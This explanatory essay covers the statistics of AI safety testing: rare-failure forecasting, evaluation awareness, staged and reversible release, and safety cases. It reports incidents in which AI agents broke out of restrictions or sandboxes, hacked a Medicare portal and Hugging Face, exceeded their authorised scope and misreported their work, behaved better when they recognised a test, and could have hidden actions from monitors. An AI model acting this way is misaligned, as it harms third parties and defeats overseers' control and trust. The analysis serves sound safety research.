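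In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Seeing one failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

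One way to shorten the wait is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after testers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, a flight-control program would meet the requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

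Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each later discovery takes longer and improves the program less. In their data on a command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Engineers also hoped to reach very low failure rates by combining programs with moderate ones. If three separately written programs each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, a majority vote among them would fail only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

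Multiplying failure rates can also understate the risk from an AI system with several safeguards. Suppose tests show that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, and that a separate filter misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful answers taken from elsewhere. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100 million, but the true rate may be higher because an odd wording that gets a harmful answer from the model may also get that answer past the filter. The company needs to know how often the filter misses harmful answers from this model. If the model gives one in every 10,000 requests, collecting the 30,000 harmful answers needed for that test takes 300 million requests.

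Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. If a tester starts out considering all failure rates equally likely, then after a clean run of any length she should give even odds that the next run of the same length will also be clean. For a run k times as long, the chance is 1/(k + 1). After a million clean tests, she should give a 1 in 1,001 chance that the next billion uses will all be clean. A more favourable prior would raise this figure, but if she wants even odds of a million hours without failure and can test for only 1,000 hours, she essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before she starts testing.

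In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND study behind the figure of 275 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 self-driving cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do.

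A researcher who later revisited this calculation objected that it considers only a car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to an engineers' mailing list, he argued that nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions, and that we should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. He added that strong claims are still hard to prove this way.

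For conventional engineering, Littlewood and Strigini list sources of such confidence, including simple designs and small changes to products that have already proved themselves. These are harder to find for a large language model, because training, rather than a designer, sets its billions of internal numbers. A developer could appeal to its own record instead. But if ten earlier models were all safe enough, Laplace's rule of succession still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be, and that assumes the new model is no different in kind from the old ones.

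### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

We learn more from a test that the system passes if we can also measure how close it came to failing. A language model produces an answer piece by piece, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. We can multiply the probabilities of the pieces in a particular harmful answer to find the chance that the model gives it, even if that chance is one in a million, without asking the question a million times.

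Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They measure this probability for a small set of queries, look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger, and extend the trend.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. Going from the first group to the second, which is ten times rarer, reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method's assumption that each further tenfold step also reduces the exponent by a third, the chance is at least about 1 in 460 for the riskiest 0.01% and 1 in 60 for the riskiest 0.001%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answers,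 but should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce one about once in every 60 attempts.

The assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel pattern. The theory doesn't give a sample size at which the pattern fits well enough. The method for dealing with finite tests therefore relies on a result about the limit, and only experiments can show whether it works with 1,000 queries.

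The main experiment used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

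These figures are for the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. They predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time. They also tested whether instructions that give a model a particular job, such as health assistant, could lead it to choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test set had made a misaligned choice more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 14 percentage points on average.

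The longest forecasts in the study covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation along the same line. Butler and Finelli would disagree, since they argued that experiments can show that a reliability model is wrong where failures are common enough to observe, but can never show that it is right where failures are too rare. The company can check a forecast of a failure within the next 100,000 queries by running them, but it can't check a forecast of no failures in the next billion before release.

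Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss if it checks only one answer to each question. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

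Testers can use *importance sampling* to estimate the rate of a rare harmful answer from fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model's internal calculations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered copy gives a harmful answer in 1 run in 10 and the original would give it in 1 in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. In 500 runs, the copy gives the answer about 50 times, which the correction turns into an estimate of 1 in 10,000. In 500 runs of the original, there is a 95% chance that the answer never appears.

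This estimate also converges to the true value as the sample grows, but the tester can't tell from that when to stop sampling. If the altered copy rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original gives, a modest sample may contain none. Angell and colleagues check their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which works for probabilities near 1 in 10,000 but not for much smaller ones. They also find that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. An accurate figure for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model will respond to real users.

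In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe another method, which needs no access to the model's internal workings. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, and searches near them for worse. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

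But these probabilities depend on how the random prompts are generated, and the generator doesn't imitate real users. Eshra and colleagues say their results don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur after release. They contrast their method with OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, which uses conversations resembling real use but can't measure behaviour that is too rare. Neither method gives the company both realistic prompts and a precise estimate of very rare failures.

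Tests meant only to find a failure don't have to represent actual use. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with prompts that a model has passed in its first few tries, and ranks them to decide which to test further. This may refute a claim of safety sooner. But if the search finds no failures, the company can't use that result in the clean-test formula, because the formula assumes a random sample of use.

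### When tests differ from use

Even a very large random sample is evidence only about the conditions it came from. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to calculate one user's reliability figure from the other's. People may also change their behaviour in response to an AI system's release. Jones and colleagues note that attackers can adapt their queries to a model's answers, and that users may try new tasks as models become more capable. Their experiments don't cover such changes, because the test queries and the later queries come from the same source.

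A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that explicit signs of a model recognising a test in its written reasoning had risen from 2% to 20.6% of cases in one experimental run. They also found evidence that models misbehave less when they recognise a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises none of 3,000 tests, it has a 5% chance of passing them all. If it recognises 20.6% of them, only about 2,380 can reveal the problem, and that chance rises to 9%. Running about a quarter more tests would bring it back to 5%. If the model recognises 99% of the 3,000 tests, only 30 can reveal the problem, and it passes them all 97% of the time. If it recognises every test, no number of tests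 can reveal the problem.

This calculation assumes that recognition is equally likely in every test. It may be most likely in the tests that matter, since an obvious opportunity to do something forbidden is also an obvious sign of a test. If so, even a recognition rate of 20.6% could hide most of the failures. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning doesn't set an upper limit on how often it recognises tests.

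### A new version needs a new record

When testers find a failure, the developer usually tries to fix it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which may be far worse than the old one. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. For a language model, the fix may be further training, which can change its behaviour on queries unrelated to the original failure.

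How much of the old record still counts depends on how confident the company is that the update did no harm. As with the self-driving car that moves from winter to summer, more evidence about the old conditions can't make up for doubts about how well they compare with the new ones. The company may also have little time to build a new record. OpenAI, for example, began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

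Passing the test that found the failure is particularly weak evidence that the failure has been fixed. If the developer trained the model on that test or similar ones, the model may pass because it learned those cases, and still fail elsewhere as often as before.

Even with fresh tests every time, a company that keeps trying new versions has many chances to pass by luck. Suppose every version fails on average once in 1,000 uses, and the company releases the first version to pass 3,000 tests without a failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so at least one of the first 14 will more likely than not pass. The company could then report 3,000 clean tests for a version no better than those it rejected.

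### Failures common enough to measure

Some failures don't require any of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulations in which a model could launch a *supply-chain attack* by tampering with software that others rely on. Nobody had asked the model to attack anything, and the targets were outside its assigned task. According to The Next Web's report *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

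With an attack rate of 29.2%, there is about a 3% chance of seeing no attack in ten runs. With a rate of 6.3%, 47 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. About 50 runs of each model would usually be enough to show that the first model has the higher rate.

These results refute the claim that the models never attack targets outside their task. They don't show how often the models would do so in use, because the Institute used a simulated environment and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to catch dangerous activity. If a later model made no attacks in 47 runs, the Institute could exclude a rate of 6.3% under the same conditions, but not one of 0.1%.

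### When developers stop testing

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of tests before release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes went on with a project without asking for permission.

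If the claim was that this version always stays within its authorised scope, OpenAI could tell from the first clear violation that it was false, just as an ornithologist can tell from one white raven that not all ravens are black.

The standard for release was probably less strict than that. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up on hard tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not publicly identify. A comparison of failure rates can be wrong by chance, so a single violation doesn't show which model fails more often. The press reports give neither the failure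 rates nor the threshold for release, so outsiders can't calculate how likely these tests were to reject a good model or pass a bad one.

If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, OpenAI would have learned only that its failures were either too rare for those tests to find or limited to situations they didn't cover. Whether to release it would then have depended on how much harm such failures could do and how likely the company thought they were.

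Developers also need a rule for inconclusive tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber capability, and had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls.

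In September OpenAI announced that the model had reached that level, which Mint describes as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find new weaknesses in secure systems and develop attacks without step-by-step human help. Finite tests can establish that a model has such an ability, because testers can observe it succeeding, but not that it lacks one, since a better prompt or another tool might bring it out.

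A rule that requires safeguards until tests rule out a danger lets a developer act by its deadline, before it knows for certain whether the danger is present. The developer must still decide which tests would be enough to rule out the danger, and it needs evidence that the safeguards work.

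## When a release can be withdrawn after a failure

A company that can withdraw its AI system doesn't have to be right about its safety on the day of release. It can act on its current judgment that the system is safe to use, and correct that judgment if the system fails. Meanwhile, people using the system supply far more observations than the tests did.

Suppose the system answers customers' questions about their bills, and a failure means overcharging someone, which costs £100 to put right. The company uses each version until it fails, then withdraws it. This is the bold raven method again, so the company never learns for certain that a version is safe.

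When a release can be withdrawn after a failure, a limit on the number of corrections can also limit the harm done between them, which it didn't for the engineer's manual. A hidden fault does no harm until the system fails, and that failure also shows that the "safe" verdict was wrong. If the company notices every failure at once, each false "safe" costs it £100.

### Eleven failures

The company will usually take some time to notice a failure. Suppose a version fails at random once in 10,000 uses on average, and customers use it another 100,000 times after the first failure before the company notices and withdraws it. Those uses lead to about ten more failures, so the false verdict results in about 11 failures, which cost about £1,100.

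If the failure rate is p, the lag is L uses and each failure does harm h, the expected harm from one false verdict is

(1 + pL) × h.

| Failure rate | Average uses up to the first failure | Expected failures with a lag of 100,000 uses | Expected failures with a lag of 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,001 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1.1 | 1.001 |

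Rare failures, which tests can't find, do the least harm here because few of them occur during the lag between the first failure and the withdrawal. Common failures would do much more harm, but tests usually catch them. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a lag of 100,000 uses would bring the expected total to 101 failures, which is the first one plus 100 during the lag.

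To limit the total cost of its mistakes, the company also needs a bound on mind changes. Suppose a repair can introduce a new fault, but the company knows that at most three versions will be faulty. If each faulty version fails once in 10,000 uses, the company should expect about 33 failures and a bill of £3,300. Even if every use failed, each faulty version could cause at most 100,001 failures. The company can therefore work out how much it stands to lose if the version now in use is faulty, even though it may never learn that the version is safe.

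A bound on mind changes limits the total harm only if the delay before withdrawal and the harm per failure are limited too. If customers never notice that the system has overcharged them by a few pence, the company may never withdraw it, and the bound won't limit the total harm.

### Releasing in stages

The number of uses during the lag depends on how many people have the system. Suppose the company always takes ten days to notice a failure. If 1,000 customers each ask ten questions a day, they ask 100,000 questions in that time. At a billion questions a day, customers would ask ten billion, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a million failures.

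This is a reason for *staged deployment*. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) describes staged deployment as releasing a model in steps, for example to a small group of internal testers first, and evaluating it along the way.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 tests, then allows 9,000 uses, then 90,000, so that each stage brings the total to ten times what it was. At the end of each stage it checks every answer, and it continues only if it finds no failures. A stage that begins after M clean tests and uses contains 9M further uses. If the failure rate is p, the company reaches this stage with probability (1 − p)^M and, if it does, can expect 9Mp failures there. The stage therefore adds 9Mp(1 − p)^M to the expected number of failures, which is at most about 3.3 whatever the value of p. The total over all stages is always below five.

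The company can expect fewer than five failures in use, whatever the failure rate is. A version that fails often will probably fail in an early stage, when few people have it, and a version that fails rarely will do little harm even in a later stage. This guarantee about harm is uniform, but the company has no guarantee about when its verdict will be final.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same from stage to stage. That may be false if someone who wants to misuse the system waits until everybody has it. The calculation also leaves out who suffers the failures. A critic quoted in Fortune called OpenAI's approach to safety "reckless experimenting on the public", and people who never agreed to take part may object even to a small expected number of failures.

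### Withdrawing a model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small release that the company reversed. Its staff had limited, monitored access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. They saw it take unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it got past restrictions on outside access and also posted them on a public website.

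OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is limited evidence about new failures, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention since restoring access, but that period covers only several weeks.

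OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but this didn't fully undo the release either, because other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own work. That did little harm in this case.

Companies have also reversed public releases. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update three days later because it made the model too eager to please. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), the company admitted that it had released the update despite concerns from its expert testers.

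### Failures that nobody can undo

Withdrawing the system sooner reduces pL, the expected number of failures during the lag, but it can't prevent the first failure. If an AI system explains to someone how to make a chemical weapon, that person still has the explanation after the company withdraws the system.

In the staged release, a version that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing the first 1,000 tests, in which case its first failure happens to a customer. The company can expect about four failures in use, which may be acceptable if each costs £100. If one failure would be a disaster, the relevant figure is the 90% chance of a false "safe" verdict, because correcting the verdict after a failure does not help the people already harmed.

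OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for tracking a severe risk. Withdrawing a system after a failure would be too late to prevent instantaneous harm and wouldn't repair irremediable harm. The policy therefore requires safeguards before OpenAI releases models with "high" capability in the tracked areas.

Some releases can't be reversed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a developer may publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, or only let people use the model through an online interface. The developer can shut down the interface but can't recall downloaded copies of the weights.

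Smaller failures can be irreversible too. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency that deals with cyber security, says that an AI assistant used to book gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it.

Monitoring still helps prevent irreversible harm if a harmless warning usually comes first. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a system's dangerous answers and alerts the company each time. If the company withdraws the system at the first alert, there is about a 1% chance that a dangerous answer gets through, however often the system produces them. If the system produces one dangerous answer every 10,000 uses and the company takes another 100,000 uses to react, that chance rises to about 10%. These figures assume that the filter is equally likely to miss any dangerous answer. If it always misses one kind, the company will get no warning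 about that kind.

### An agent that has to try everything

An agent that learns by acting may destroy its own chance to correct a mistake, unlike the ornithologist, who can watch ravens indefinitely without harming herself or them. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a result about this risk for *reinforcement learners*, programs that receive a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and learn to choose actions that bring high rewards.

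A reinforcement learner's *value* at any time is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on, with distant rewards counting for little. One form of success in the limit is *strong asymptotic optimality*, which requires that in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the learner's value approaches the highest value possible from its current position, with probability 1.

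The standard is easy to meet after a disaster because the agent is compared with other policies only from its current position. If the agent falls into a trap where every reward is zero, no other policy could do better from there, so the agent counts as optimal.

The theorem assumes *No Heaven*, which means that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is still accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps coming up in which a plan of fixed length would cause it with at least some fixed probability.

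If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act to become unable to harm itself.

The proof resembles the argument about the next raven. Suppose the agent tries some plan only a finite number of times, even though the situation it applies to keeps coming up. Everything the agent observes also fits another environment, where one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. To be optimal there too, the agent must try the plan again. The same holds after any number of attempts, so it must try every such plan infinitely often. If a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 attempts and no chance of surviving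 infinitely many.

The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already gets nearly maximal rewards has nothing better to look for. Cohen and colleagues say their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even if the assumption is false. They also prove a slightly weaker theorem for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming the environment is *ergodic*, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then recover from every mistake. A company makes a similar assumption when it counts on being able to withdraw a system after a failure.

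An agent can also survive by giving up the guarantee. In one example from the paper, a safe action always brings a reward of 1/2. A second action brings nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. An agent that maximises its expected reward has reason to try the second action early. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it sees less than a 1% chance that the action will ever bring a reward. Trying again isn't worth giving up the safe reward, so the agent never does, even though the second action may start bringing a reward at step 200. Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable to stop exploring like this when exploration is dangerous.

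They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose some of its actions, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance it hands over a decision falls to zero. In a simple environment with traps, Mentee did better than both existing asymptotically optimal agents and its mentor. But it is only as safe as the mentor, so the mentor must be someone we can trust to avoid the disaster.

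The result challenges the view that a method must at least succeed in the limit. If inquiry requires dangerous actions, meeting that requirement can destroy the inquirer. However, the theorem doesn't establish when the destruction will happen, and it applies only to agents that have to succeed in every computable environment. An agent that can rule out the environments in which one more attempt leads to paradise doesn't have to keep trying.

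A company that releases a new version after every withdrawal faces a similar risk if the danger never falls. If each release has an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible disaster, a disaster is more likely than not by the 69th release. If at most three versions can be dangerous, the total chance of disaster stays below 3%. A bound on mind changes is still useful here, but only because it limits how many times the company takes the risk.

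### Eighty-four days

A 2026 incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, showed how long the lag can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that a minister released to parliament in November.

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

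OpenAI took 54 days to find out and another 30 to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The company sent its email to a mailbox that the public uses to report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

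OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The harm therefore seems to have been small, but this depended on what the portal contained, since nobody stopped the agent in time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government's systems also failed to detect the breach.

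The agent was running in an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the company had no public release to withdraw. The incident is still relevant to the argument for reversible release because that argument depends on noticing failures quickly. Telling the people affected is also part of limiting the harm, since Services Australia couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

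In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI didn't notice for a week. An internal alert came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later admitted in a report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

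OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter lag. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause it unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. One hour is about 1,300 times shorter than 54 days, so at a steady rate of use the expected number of failures during the lag would fall by the same factor. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

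But the hour begins only when the monitoring system detects something. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

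### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also reversed its verdict that training could safely continue. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capability. It used the pause to strengthen and test its research environments, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

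In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The company then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it now believes it should train such models without any live internet access.

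These pauses show that a developer can reverse a decision during training, but they don't bound the number of mind changes. OpenAI's work in August didn't prevent the escape in September, and finding more weaknesses afterwards doesn't establish how many are left. Eleven days is a limited delay if it happens twice, but nobody has shown how many more pauses there will be.

A developer also has less reason to pause if its competitors carry on. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards. Anthropic also delayed preliminary training of new models by six weeks, but it said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

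### Safety cases and when to reopen them

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

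Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought fully carrying it out would be far better than current practice.

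The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public release. They recommend live monitoring that can automatically pause a training run, and tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They also recommend checking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting levels at which training must stop.

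These measures provide some reasons to reopen a safety case, but its definition suggests a more general rule. A safety case is an argument, so a developer should reopen it when one of its premises turns out to be false or no longer applies. If the case assumes that models can't reach the internet, the developer should reopen it after an escape like the one in September. The same applies after a flaw in monitoring like the one METR and Redwood found, if the case relies on that monitoring. If the case assumes that failures are discovered within an hour, a breach discovered after 54 days disproves that assumption, even if the breach did little harm.

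A developer should also reopen a case when new evidence emerges about what a model can do, even if nothing has failed. In August, for example, OpenAI's concerns about Astra's cyber capability led it to monitor every use of the model with tools. When the first failure would be irreversible, a developer has to rely on this kind of evidence, because reopening the case after a failure would be too late.

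By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. On 30 November it proposed that developers agree on common capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models' behaviour. InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play. Under the proposal as it stands, a developer whose safety case fails would still decide for itself whether to stop.
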